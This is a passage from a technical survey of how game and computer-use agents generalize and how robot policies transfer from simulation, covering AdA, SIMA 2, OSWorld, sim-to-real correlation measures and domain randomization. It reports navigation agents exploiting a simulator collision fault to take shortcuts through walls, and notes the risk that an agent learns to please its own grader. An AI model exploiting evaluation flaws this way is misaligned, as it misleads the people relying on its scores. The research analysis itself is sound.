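On 1,000 held-out tasks, extra attempts improved AdA's score in more than 80% of cases. It kept improving up to 13 attempts, although it never had more than six in training. The team also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks, and its scores rose about as steeply with each attempt as theirs did. The people complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. The people could solve some tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which is rarely necessary in XLand.

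To test the effect of breadth, the team used networks of two sizes and compared training on 200 million tasks with training on 25 billion at the same size. The larger pool gave better results on held-out tasks, especially the ones the agents found hardest, and the larger network benefited more. Variety therefore still helped at a scale far beyond anything Universe offered. But AdA needed 100 billion training steps, or about 420 years of play, to become a quick learner, and all of that play was in one kind of world.

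### SIMA 2: starting from a pretrained model

SIMA 2 started with much more knowledge because Google DeepMind built it on Gemini, a general-purpose model already trained on a vast amount of text and images. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that sees a 3D game as video and responds with keystrokes and mouse movements, an interface very close to Universe's. It trained in ten environments, seven of them commercial games. Most of the training data were recordings of people playing. The agent then trained with RL on tasks that a program could check, often by reading text on the screen, much as Universe had read scores.

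The team held back two games for testing: Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games. It completed 26 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task at least some of the time, compared with two for SIMA 1.

People who had never played these games succeeded on 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The paper concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a first-time player but cautions against comparing the numbers directly. People often failed because they ran out of time, while the agent failed because it explored badly. First attempts also understate people's ability, since people pick up the basics of a game within two or three tasks.

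It is tempting to read these results as an experiment on whether pretraining or practice matters more:

| Agent | General pretraining | Practice in many games | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | Yes | No | 3.2% success in the ten training environments |
| Gemini Pro, a larger model | Yes | No | 7.0% in the same environments |
| SIMA 1 | For vision only | Yes | About half of SIMA 2's success rate in the training environments; 2 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task |
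| SIMA 2 | Yes | Yes | 26 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task |

The table shows that pretraining alone was not enough, at least for the Gemini models of 2025. It also suggests that pretraining greatly helped an agent that had also practiced. But the comparison isn't controlled, because SIMA 2 also had an extra training game and new examples of reasoning and dialogue written by Gemini. No version of Gemini was trained on just one game, so the results don't show what the variety of games contributed.

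A clean experiment would train the same network with and without pretraining, on one game and on ten, with the same total amount of practice. The studies so far cover parts of this. Shaw and colleagues varied the pretraining of the screen-reading agent described earlier, using the same tasks throughout. The AdA team varied the number of tasks, without any pretraining on human text or images. Each change helped, but these two experiments cannot show how much task variety adds for a pretrained network.

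Game practice also lowered scores on tests unrelated to games. SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15% lower on mathematics and almost 20% lower on science questions. The paper calls these reductions modest.

### Practice in generated worlds

Human recordings are slow to collect, so the SIMA team also let its agent, SIMA 2, practice by itself in the game ASKA. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model watched the video and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The team then trained the agent on its own scored attempts. With 50 as the passing score, the agent at first passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and by the end it passed all of them. Its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours.

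Because the same kind of Gemini score served as both the reward and the final grade, some of this improvement could come from learning to do what Gemini scores highly. A separate test makes it less likely that this explains all of the improvement. With a person giving it instructions, the improved agent got much further in ASKA than the original SIMA 2, and built a shelter within an hour.

The team repeated the process in worlds generated by Genie 3, a learned world model, which is a neural network that simulates how an environment responds to actions. Given a text description, Genie 3 produces a photorealistic scene that a user can move through in real time. SIMA 2 practiced in city scenes, mainly navigating to objects, and the team then tested it in natural landscapes. Its scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the landscape tasks.

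If training in generated worlds works more widely, people will no longer have to program each new world, which was a bottleneck for Universe, Procgen and XLand. But so far the evidence is mostly about navigation. Objects in a generated world, such as a door or a cup, can also look realistic but behave incorrectly.

### Agents at a desktop

Computer-use agents are general-purpose models that operate software through the screen, keyboard and mouse, and they now do much of what OpenAI wanted from Universe. Their best-known test, OSWorld, has 369 tasks, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Each task starts from a saved state of a virtual computer and comes with a written instruction. The agent receives screenshots and sends clicks and keystrokes, and a script then inspects the computer to see whether the task is done, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient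 Computer-use Agents* (2026). The script doesn't need to find a score on the screen, as Universe did, but somebody has to write a check for every task.

Xie and colleagues released OSWorld in 2024 and measured a human success rate of about 72% on it. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), several developers had reported above-human scores on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version, by September 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 83.5%. But the original tasks are short, taking a person a median of about two minutes.

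*OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026) has 108 much longer tasks, with a median of about 1.6 hours. One of them is an expense claim that requires the agent to find receipts, check them against bank records and respond to an email that arrives halfway through. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in the paper but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. It scored 54.8% when partial progress counted, so it often did much of the work without finishing. GPT-5.5 completed about 13%. Newer models may well do better.

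The agents usually failed because they forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check their work, and rarely because they couldn't find a button. Two people completed each task during quality control, which shows that the tasks are possible but doesn't give a human success rate to compare with the 20.6%.

These scores don't show how the agents learned their skills. A benchmark like OSWorld provides a saved starting state, an instruction and an automatic check, which is all RL needs, so agents can also practice on it. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, for instance, used example solutions to some OSWorld tasks to generate data, and tested on the others. Google DeepMind described SIMA 2's training environments and explained how contractors had suggested tasks for RL. But outsiders can't tell from a commercial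 model's score which desktops the model practiced on or how closely they resembled the test.

### Experience or pretraining first?

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, made the case for practice in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argue that a system can learn what people already know from human data, but that good human data is running out and doesn't contain new discoveries. An agent that learns from its own interaction keeps producing new data, which improves as the agent does. Silver and Sutton therefore expect experience to become the main source of progress. They want agents to learn over long periods instead of in short separate episodes, with rewards based on an action's effects in the world rather than a person's advance judgment of it.

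According to the pretraining-first view, an agent needs broad knowledge before it can learn much from practice. Karpathy's explanation of Universe's failure supports this view.

XLand and AdA are good evidence that experience can produce adaptable agents without human demonstrations. But people still had to design the worlds, and the agents' adaptability stayed within them; nobody has shown AdA playing Minecraft, for example. SIMA 2 had some success in games it had never practiced, which is evidence that pretraining helps, but untuned Gemini could do very little even with a carefully written prompt.

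SIMA 2's main training was also imitation of human players, which is not what Silver and Sutton mean by experience. The self-practice in ASKA is closer to their idea, but its reward came from another model's rating of a video. The most successful approach in these experiments was pretraining, then imitation, then practice, which supports Karpathy's view of the order. It does not refute Silver and Sutton, because their central claim is about going beyond human knowledge, and gathering berries in ASKA or filing an expense claim hardly tests that.

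### The same controls and the same physics

In all of these experiments, the held-out tasks have a lot in common with the training tasks. Stooke and colleagues point out that every XLand task uses the same controls, the same kind of observation and similar physics. Procgen games share the same 15 actions and image size. SIMA 2 faced a bigger change, with unfamiliar menus and rules, but it still used a keyboard and mouse, and games tend to follow similar conventions. For a pretrained model, it is also less clear which tasks count as held-out, because the web has a lot of writing about Minecraft.

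The SIMA 2 paper suggests that such an agent might eventually control a real robot through a keyboard and mouse. That would be a different kind of test, because the sensors, motors and physics would all change at once.

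## Measurements of the difference between simulated and physical sensors and motors

Aljalbout and colleagues divide the reality gap between a simulator and the physical system into two main parts. The dynamics gap compares what happens after the same action in the same state, and the perception gap compares what the sensors report about the same state:

G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

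G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

T is the transition rule and O is the sensor model, both defined earlier. D is any measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and E is an average over the states s and actions a that occur on the real robot. In the cup example, G_dyn is large if a squeeze that holds the cup in the simulator lets the real cup drop onto the table. G_perc is large if the simulated and real cameras produce very different images of the same scene.

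The performance gap is the difference between one policy's expected returns in the two environments:

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

Suppose a cup weighs 300 grams, and the simulator sets the coefficient of friction between cup and fingers at 0.6 when it is really 0.3. To lift the cup, each of the two fingers must press with about 2.5 newtons in the simulator but 4.9 in reality. A policy that presses with 10 newtons per finger lifts the cup in both places, so its performance gap is zero even though the friction is wrong by a factor of two. A policy that learned to press with 3 newtons always lifts the simulated cup but always fails to lift the real one.

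The reality gap is an average over states, so a simulator can be accurate in almost all of them and still be badly wrong in the few that determine whether a grasp holds or slips.

### From the camera to the gripper

A camera's lens can add flare and colored fringes, and many cameras read out the image row by row, which makes moving objects look slanted. Simple renderers model an ideal pinhole camera, which has none of these faults. Depth cameras lose data at the edges of objects, and other light in the room can interfere with them, but simulated depth images usually omit these effects.

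The constant-size noise that simulators add is usually Gaussian, meaning the errors follow a bell curve. If the errors are also independent from frame to frame, a policy can reduce them by averaging, and 16 frames are enough to cut the typical error to a quarter. Real errors tend to persist over time. If a shiny cup appears two centimeters too far away in one frame, it probably will in the next as well, so averaging the frames won't correct the distance.

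The policy now sends a command to lower the gripper. If messages stop arriving for long enough, many robots slow to a safe stop, a behavior that simulators almost never include. Otherwise, the manufacturer's low-level controller turns the command into a motor signal. The controller's hidden filters may smooth the signal to suppress vibration or limit how fast it changes.

The power electronics then add a delay of hundreds of microseconds. They can produce only a limited number of power levels, so a very small command may cause no movement. The motor adds its own lag, and when it reverses, it first has to take up the slack in the gears, known as backlash. On a mobile robot, the battery's voltage drops under heavy load, which lowers the maximum force of every joint. The drop also depends on the battery's age and temperature, and simulators rarely model it.

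Simulators simplify the contact between the fingers and the cup. They also usually treat the arm as rigid, although a real one bends slightly. They replace detailed shapes with simple ones and check for contact only at intervals. If the checks are two milliseconds apart, a finger moving at one meter a second travels two millimeters between them. Real robots also have safety systems, such as virtual walls and current limits, that can override a command the simulator would have carried out.

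A list like this doesn't show which differences matter. Zakka and colleagues simulated a gripper delay of up to a quarter of a second, which is hundreds of times as long as the delay in the power electronics and longer than Universe's average delay over the internet.

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) measured another large difference, in how accurately the agent knew its position. The simulated agents always knew their exact position. The real robot had to stop within about 20 centimeters of its goal, but its position estimate, based on its wheels and motion sensors, was wrong by about 40 centimeters on average. A laser scanner reduced the error to about 7 centimeters.

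In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of perception and dynamics by running policies on a physical arm, with real contacts but simulated images. They concluded that the visual mismatch caused most of the error in their simulator. The arm moved rigid objects on a table, and dynamics may well matter more for a running robot or a soft object.

### Fitting the simulator to the machine

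System identification means measuring a real machine to set the simulator's parameters. An engineer sends a robot arm a known series of commands, records how it moves, and runs the same commands in the simulator. The engineer then adjusts parameters such as mass, friction and delay until the two motions match. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a trend toward repeating this process with new data from each round of physical tests.

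The data may fit more than one set of parameters. The force needed to slide a cup along a table depends on its mass multiplied by its coefficient of friction, so a heavy, slippery cup and a light, grippy one can take the same force to slide, even though the gripper would have to hold them quite differently. The robot's parameters also change as its parts wear and warm up.

A more basic problem is that the simulator's equations can have the wrong form. If a simulator models a flexible arm as rigid, no choice of mass or friction will make the arm bend. Engineers can then train a neural network to correct the simulator's predictions, as later researchers did with learned models of motors. They can also accept some uncertainty about the parameters and use domain randomization.

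### Replay error, correlation and success rate

The cheapest way to check a simulator is to replay a recorded run. A researcher takes the actions from a real run of T steps, repeats them in simulation, and compares the states at each step:

E_replay = (1/T) Σ ‖ s_t(sim) − s_t(real) ‖²

Replaying recorded robot actions in simulation needs no new robot time. But the policy can't react during a replay, so a small early error that a working policy would have corrected can grow. Replay also doesn't test the simulated camera, because the actions are already fixed.

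The sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), which Kadian and colleagues introduced, requires several policies. Researchers test each in both environments and calculate the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

r = Σ (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √( Σ (x_i − x̄)² · Σ (y_i − ȳ)² )

Here x_i is policy i's score in simulation, y_i is its score on the robot, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. An r of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. r can be 1 even when the simulated and real scores differ. For example, r is 1 if three policies succeed 20%, 30% and 40% of the time in simulation and 40%, 60% and 80% of the time on the robot.

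The third measure is the real-world success rate, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Users of the robot care about this rate, but measuring it precisely takes many attempts. With 20 attempts and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points.

Many recent studies also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, researchers find all the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real success rate among those pairs. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies. A value of 0 is ideal, and misranking two policies with nearly equal real success rates raises it only slightly.

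### Nine agents in a simulator and a real room

Kadian and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research and Georgia Tech, tested whether the winner of a simulated navigation contest would also perform best on a physical robot. They trained nine agents with RL in Habitat, a simulator built around 3D scans of real interiors. The agents differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings during training. Each had to stop within 20 centimeters of a given point, and could move forward 25 centimeters or turn 30 degrees at a time.

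The team placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5-by-10-meter room that none of the agents had trained in, then scanned three layouts and loaded the scans into Habitat. Each agent made five trips in each layout and repeated each trip three times, both in simulation and on a small wheeled robot, for a total of 810 runs. The physical runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

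With settings close to those of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, nearly every agent succeeded almost all the time in simulation. On the robot, their success rates varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. The challenge ranked agents by success weighted by path length (SPL), which is zero for a failed trip and otherwise compares the shortest possible route with the one the agent took. The correlation for SPL was 0.603, but 9 of the 36 pairs of agents changed order between simulation and reality.

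Much of the problem came from collisions. The real robot stopped when it touched an obstacle, but Habitat let a simulated agent slide along the surface, as many video games do because it feels smooth to human players. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if the line passed through the obstacle. Agents had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls, and some of their routes were measured as shorter than the shortest possible route.

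The team then tried every combination of sliding on or off and 11 levels of simulated motor noise. The best setting was no sliding and no noise:

| Measure | Contest settings | Corrected simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

The corrected simulator also put the agent that did best on the robot clearly first. Under the contest settings, that agent had scored 0.81 in simulation, barely ahead of two others at 0.80 that had trained with sliding. In the real room, it scored 0.74, while the other two scored 0.61 and 0.58.

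System identification does not always make a simulator more accurate. The noise model came from motion-capture measurements of this type of robot, yet the simulator predicted best without it. The researchers suggest that the measurements may not reflect the conditions in their room.

The corrected figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the settings that gave the best correlation for these nine agents in this room and did not test them on other agents. With nine agents, the 95% interval around 0.844 is roughly 0.4 to 0.97. The explanation is more convincing than the coefficient, since the team found a specific fault in the simulator and saw agents exploiting it. In a much larger collection of scanned buildings, the simulated SPL of one agent trained with sliding on fell from 0.66 to 0.35 when sliding was turned off.

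### Rebuilt and generated test worlds

Later work on robot arms also found that a standard benchmark can poorly predict results on a particular robot. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 between a general simulated benchmark and real results on four tasks, so methods that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. With simulations built to closely match the real setups, the correlation was 0.895.

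Jain and colleagues found a similar problem with Libero, a popular simulated benchmark. They tested vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are pretrained vision and language models further trained to output robot actions. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95% on Libero, but their performance on a real arm ranged from poor to very good.

One solution is to rebuild the real scene in simulation. For PolaRiS, a person films the room for a few minutes, and software turns the video into a realistic 3D scene connected to a physics simulator. Each scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the process, and *WorldComposer* (2026) describes a similar system. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) instead compares three existing simulators, VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM, on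 matching tasks.

Other teams use learned world models that generate video of what the robot's actions would cause. Google DeepMind adapted its Veo video generator for *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). *ProWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describe two later systems.

| Study | Test world | Policies and real tests | Agreement with the real robot |
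| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jain and colleagues | Scenes rebuilt from video | 4 VLAs, 20 attempts each in 6 scenes | Mean r = 0.9, lowest scene 0.81 |
| Ranawaka and colleagues | Scenes rebuilt from video | 5 policy types, 7 tasks | Mean r = 0.911, MMRV 0.018 |
| *WorldComposer* | Scenes modeled on real ones | 4 policies, 3 tasks | r = 0.91 |
| *A Practical Recipe* | Three existing simulators | 5 VLAs, 1,115 attempts in all | Mean r = 0.402 (SIMPLER), 0.725 (VLA-Arena), 0.785 (REALM) |
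| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies* | Generated video | 8 versions of a policy, over 1,600 attempts in all | Accurate ranking on familiar tasks, but predicted success too low |
| *ProWorld* | Generated video and joint readings | 3 policies, 4 tasks | r = 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Generated video | 6 policies, 90 sessions each | r = 0.983, MMRV 0.002 |

Several of these correlations are high, but they come from very few policies. With four policies, even an r of 0.95 would arise by chance about one time in 20. Jain and colleagues' result is stronger because the correlation was high in each of the six scenes.

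Agreement between simulated and real results also depends on what changes in the test. The comparison of three simulators found that VLA-Arena predicted the effect of rewording the instructions almost perfectly (r = 0.987), but predicted the effect of changes in lighting or image quality poorly (r = 0.241). *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) ran five policies through 3,876 episodes in SimplerEnv, a simulator for testing real-robot policies. The resulting ranking of the policies matched published robot results about as closely as a ranking with 8 of the 10 pairs in the right order.

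A correlation may not hold on new tasks either. On Ranawaka and colleagues' seven tasks, which included two-armed work and opening furniture, PolaRiS's correlation was more than 0.59 lower than SimFoundry's. The comparison put PolaRiS at a disadvantage because it omitted a step that PolaRiS's designers consider essential, which is to train each policy briefly on simulated demonstrations from other scenes so that it adapts to the look of simulated images. In the study of three simulators, such training raised REALM's average correlation from 0.785 to 0.878. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies' sensitivity to different changes matched reality less closely than with no extra training.

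The highest correlation in the table comes from an easier test. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model predicted how each session would end from its first image and the actions the policy had already taken. In the Veo and ProWorld studies, the policy instead had to react to generated images, so an error in one image could affect its next action.

World models also tend to generate successes that did not happen. *DreamTrue* (2026) used a conventional simulator as its reference and found that existing models often showed a completed task after the robot had failed to grasp the object, especially for policies that rarely succeeded. Veo's predictions of success were instead too low, although it sometimes made a new object appear out of nowhere. Its episodes lasted only eight seconds.

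Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, studied what makes a world model good at this job. They collected 324,000 generated clips and joined them into episodes of 20 to 30 clips, and people compared the outcomes with real runs. Following the robot's actions accurately over a long episode mattered more than producing realistic images. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Jain and colleagues' finding about visual mismatch, because their simulator already had a physics engine to track the objects, whereas a video model has to get both the motion and the images right.

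### What a high correlation can support

A high correlation is a good reason to use a simulator to compare similar policies on similar tasks. *Real-to-sim-to-real* (World Labs, 2026) argues that a simulation doesn't need to match real success rates as long as it leads to the same decisions. The company tested this on one task, passing a cube between two arms, with 2,000 simulated and 100 real attempts per version of the policy. It reports that the simulated and real rankings agreed. A team could use such a simulator to discard most weak versions and keep robot time for the best ones.

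Choosing among the best policies in simulation is harder. Suppose four policies succeed 10%, 80%, 82% and 84% of the time on the robot, and 12%, 84%, 82% and 80% in simulation. The simulator ranks the top three in reverse order, but the correlation is still 0.996 because the first policy is far worse than the others in both settings. MMRV is only 0.025 because the success rates of the misranked policies differ by at most four percentage points on the robot.

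A coefficient measured on old policies may not hold for a new one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may give wrong results for a policy that reaches new states or exploits a modeling error. Further RL in the same simulator makes wrong results more likely, as with the agents that slid along walls.

A similar success rate also does not mean that policies fail in the same way. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with a conventional simulator, using five policies on 20 two-armed tasks. The best model's results correlated with the simulator's at 0.597 for success, but only 0.052 for the stage at which each policy failed. Repeating the runs in the conventional simulator gave correlations of 0.942 and 0.903, so chance explains little of the disagreement.

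In 95.2% of comparisons involving small scene changes that sharply reduced a policy's success, the world models understated the size of the change in success. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut success from 100% to zero. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, and the two that predicted a decline put it at only 20 percentage points. The reference was a simulator, so these figures don't directly measure errors in predicting how real robots behave, but they show that a model can fail to predict when a policy will stop working.

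A correlation between success rates is almost useless for predicting rare failures. Policies that succeed 97% and 99.9% of the time differ by less than three points, which hardly affects r or MMRV, but the first fails 30 times as often as the second. The cause of a rare failure may also be a detail that the simulator leaves out. For example, if the simulated battery is perfect, even a million runs will not include a fall caused by low voltage.

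Simulated tests can still find failures worth checking. Google DeepMind used Veo to generate scenes with hazards and looked for unsafe behavior. In one, a person said "Quick, grab the red block!" and the robot's gripper touched the person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team reproduced both failures on a real robot with props. This showed that the failures were possible, but did not measure how often they would happen or how many others were missing from the generated scenes.

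Measuring how often a rare failure happens takes a lot of robot time. If a robot completes 100 independent attempts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If each attempt took six minutes, as in Kadian and colleagues' room, testing one policy under one set of conditions would take 300 hours.

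## Transfer experiments with cameras and robot hands

System identification can leave an engineer unsure whether a cup's coefficient of friction is 0.3 or 0.6. With domain randomization, the engineer trains the policy on a range of values instead of picking one. Researchers have used this method to move policies from simulators to real cameras, grippers and robot hands since about 2017.

### How domain randomization works

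1. The engineer lists the parameters of the simulator that are uncertain, such as friction, mass, motor delay, lighting and camera position. Together they form a list of numbers, λ.
2. The engineer sets a range for each parameter. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually calibrate the simulator against the real machine first, so that the ranges will cover it.
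3. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random value for every parameter. This gives a new simulator, M_λ. The policy does not receive the values.
4. RL adjusts the policy to raise its average return over all these simulators.

In symbols, the best policy is

π* = arg max_π E_{λ∼P} [ J(π, M_λ) ]

where P is the distribution from which the program draws λ. The real robot does not appear in this formula. The method relies on the robot behaving enough like some of the simulators, and theorists have studied when that is enough.

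The choice of range matters a lot. Take the 300-gram cup from before, with a real coefficient of friction of 0.3, and suppose that it is a paper cup that collapses if a finger presses with more than 8 newtons. A successful lift earns 5 points, and dropping or crushing the cup costs 20. (OpenAI used these amounts for reaching a goal and dropping an object in its robot-hand experiments.) The reward also slightly favors a gentle grip. If the policy has to choose one grip force in advance, it learns the following:

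| Range of friction in training | What the policy learns | Result with the real cup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Press with 3 newtons | Drops it, because it needs 4.9 |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | Press with 7.5 newtons | Lifts it |
| 0.02 to 0.7 | Leave the cup alone | Never lifts it |

In the widest range, about 24% of the simulated cups are too slippery to lift without crushing. An attempt therefore earns about 0.76 × 5 − 0.24 × 20, or −1 point on average, while doing nothing earns 0. As a result, the policy learns not to touch even a cup it could easily lift.

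A policy with memory can do better because it can tug gently, detect whether the cup slips, and then tighten its grip or abandon the attempt. In effect, it uses the first moments of each episode to infer which simulator it is in, much as AdA inferred the hidden rules of its worlds.

Randomizing images is easier, because the color of a table doesn't affect where the cup is. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) splits a scene into relevant properties x, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones e, such as its texture. Training minimizes the network's average error over both, so the network learns to ignore e if the correct answer doesn't depend on e. A very wide range of textures may slow training down, but it doesn't push the network toward cautious behavior.

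### Locating objects from unrealistic images

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. All the training images were unrealistic scenes from a simple renderer. Every surface had a random color, a gradient or a checker pattern. The program also varied the lights, moved the camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimeters, and placed up to ten other objects on the table.

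The researchers then took 480 real images of eight geometric shapes. The network's position estimates were within about 1.5 centimeters on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimeters on simulated images. Using these estimates, a real robot picked up objects from cluttered tables in 38 of 40 attempts. Ordinary motion-planning software moved the arm, so the experiment tested only the transfer of perception. The fixed height of the table also made the task easier.

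The team removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. When the training images had no other objects, the error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimeters. Adding random noise to the images made almost no difference. With enough simulated images, the network did nearly as well without pretraining on real photographs, which the researchers had expected it to need.

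### Turning a block in a robot hand

OpenAI tried the method on physics as well as images in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained a policy to turn a block in the palm of a five-fingered robot hand until it matched a target orientation. A new target then appeared, and the trial continued until the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets in a row.

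The simulator multiplied friction by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and masses by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. It also imitated faults that its physics engine left out, such as slack in the gears, delayed commands and tracking markers that briefly vanished. To measure what each group of changes contributed, the team trained five policies and gave each ten trials on the real hand, alternating between them in case the hand changed during the tests:

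| Training | Median number of targets in a row |
| --- | --- |
| Everything randomized | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 |
| No variation in physics | 2 |
| No imitated hardware faults | 2 |
| No randomization | 0 |

This is strong evidence that randomization caused the difference, even though each policy had only ten trials and the fully randomized policy's results ranged from 1 to 50. The policy trained without randomization never got past 6. Adding sensor noise during training mattered less here because a precise motion-capture system tracked the block. When the team used cameras instead, leaving out the noise cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

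Randomization made training much slower. Learning the task in one fixed simulator took about 3 years of simulated experience, or an hour and a half of computing. Reaching the same level with everything randomized took about 100 years of experience and 50 hours of computing. The reality gap also remained large. The policy reached a median of 50 targets in simulation but only 13 on the real hand.

Policies without memory also did worse on the real hand, reaching a median of only 3 or 3.5 targets. In a single fixed simulator they learned just as well as the policy with memory, which suggests that the policy with memory used it to adapt to the particular hand and block. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could tell 80% of the time from the policy's memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

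### The Rubik's cube and automatic ranges

A year later OpenAI used the same model of hand to solve a Rubik's cube (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). A standard program called the Kociemba solver, rather than a trained network, computed the sequence of moves. The team used RL to train a policy that carried out each move with the fingers, either turning the top face by 90 degrees or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. They also trained a separate network on simulated images to estimate the cube's position and orientation.

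The researchers had spent months tuning the ranges for the block by hand. For the cube they used automatic domain randomization (ADR), which starts with a single simulator set to measured values. Sometimes the program sets one parameter to the end of its current range, such as the highest friction so far, and draws the others at random. After collecting enough results at that end, it widens the range by a fixed step if the policy did well on average and narrows it if the policy did badly. The ranges therefore grow only as fast as the policy can handle, which helps to avoid the overly cautious behavior in the cup example. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 meters per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8) and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

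The team measured the overall width of the ranges by their entropy,

H = (1/d) Σ log(φ_i^H − φ_i^L)

where d is the number of parameters and φ_i^L and φ_i^H are the ends of the range for parameter i. Policies trained with a higher H did better on the real hand. But most of them had also trained for longer, so this alone doesn't show that the width of the ranges was responsible.

A comparison on the block task is more convincing. Two policies were trained for the same time, one with the manually set ranges of 2018 and one with ADR. In simulation they performed about equally, averaging 42.5 and 40.5 targets, but on the real hand they averaged 2.7 and 13.3. A team that chose between them by simulated score would have picked the worse one. The original 2018 policy also did much worse than before, with a median of 2 instead of 13, presumably because OpenAI had since modified the hand and the manually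 set ranges had suited the earlier version.

For the cube, the team gave each policy ten trials with the same scramble. They started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up. Half of the scramble took 22 steps, including 15 face turns, and the full scramble took 43, including 26 face turns.

| Policy | How it knew the angles of the faces | Completed half | Completed all |
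| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks of training | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, several months | Cameras | 20% | 0% |

A success rate of 20% over 43 steps means the hand completed each step about 96% of the time. To finish the whole scramble nine times out of ten, it could fail only about once in 400 steps. Almost every scrambled cube needs fewer than 26 turns, so the full test was close to the worst case. The best policy trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The team also changed the simulator, the network and ADR itself during the project, so it is unclear how much of the policy's success came from ADR.

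The vision network provides some of the clearest evidence for randomization. When trained without randomization, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees on simulated images and by 129 degrees on real ones, about as bad as guessing at random. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

The policy also adapted as it worked. In 10,000 simulated trials, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about four seconds. It slowed down again when the researchers erased its memory. The real hand still managed several moves when they put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, though they didn't measure how much these changes hurt performance.

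### Fine-tuning a pretrained model in generated scenes

OpenAI's hand policies started with random weights, and each learned a single task. In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a vision-language-action model (VLA) already trained on recordings of real robots. They wanted to train it further with reinforcement learning without narrowing it to a few scenes, which often happens when a robot trains in one laboratory.

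A language model, GPT-4o, turned an instruction such as "put the pen in the pen holder" into a plan of the scene. Other software generated the objects and the background, and GPT-4o then checked for physically impossible layouts. The researchers made 100 scenes this way. The VLA trained in them for five days on eight GPUs, with random changes in lighting and in the positions of the camera, robot and objects. Its only reward was for completing the task. That was enough because the pretrained policy already succeeded in about 10% of simulated attempts, so it didn't face the exploration problem that the agents in Universe failed to overcome.

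The team also trained policies on fewer scenes and tested them on 50 scenes that they had held back:

| Number of training scenes | Success in the training scenes | Success in new scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% |
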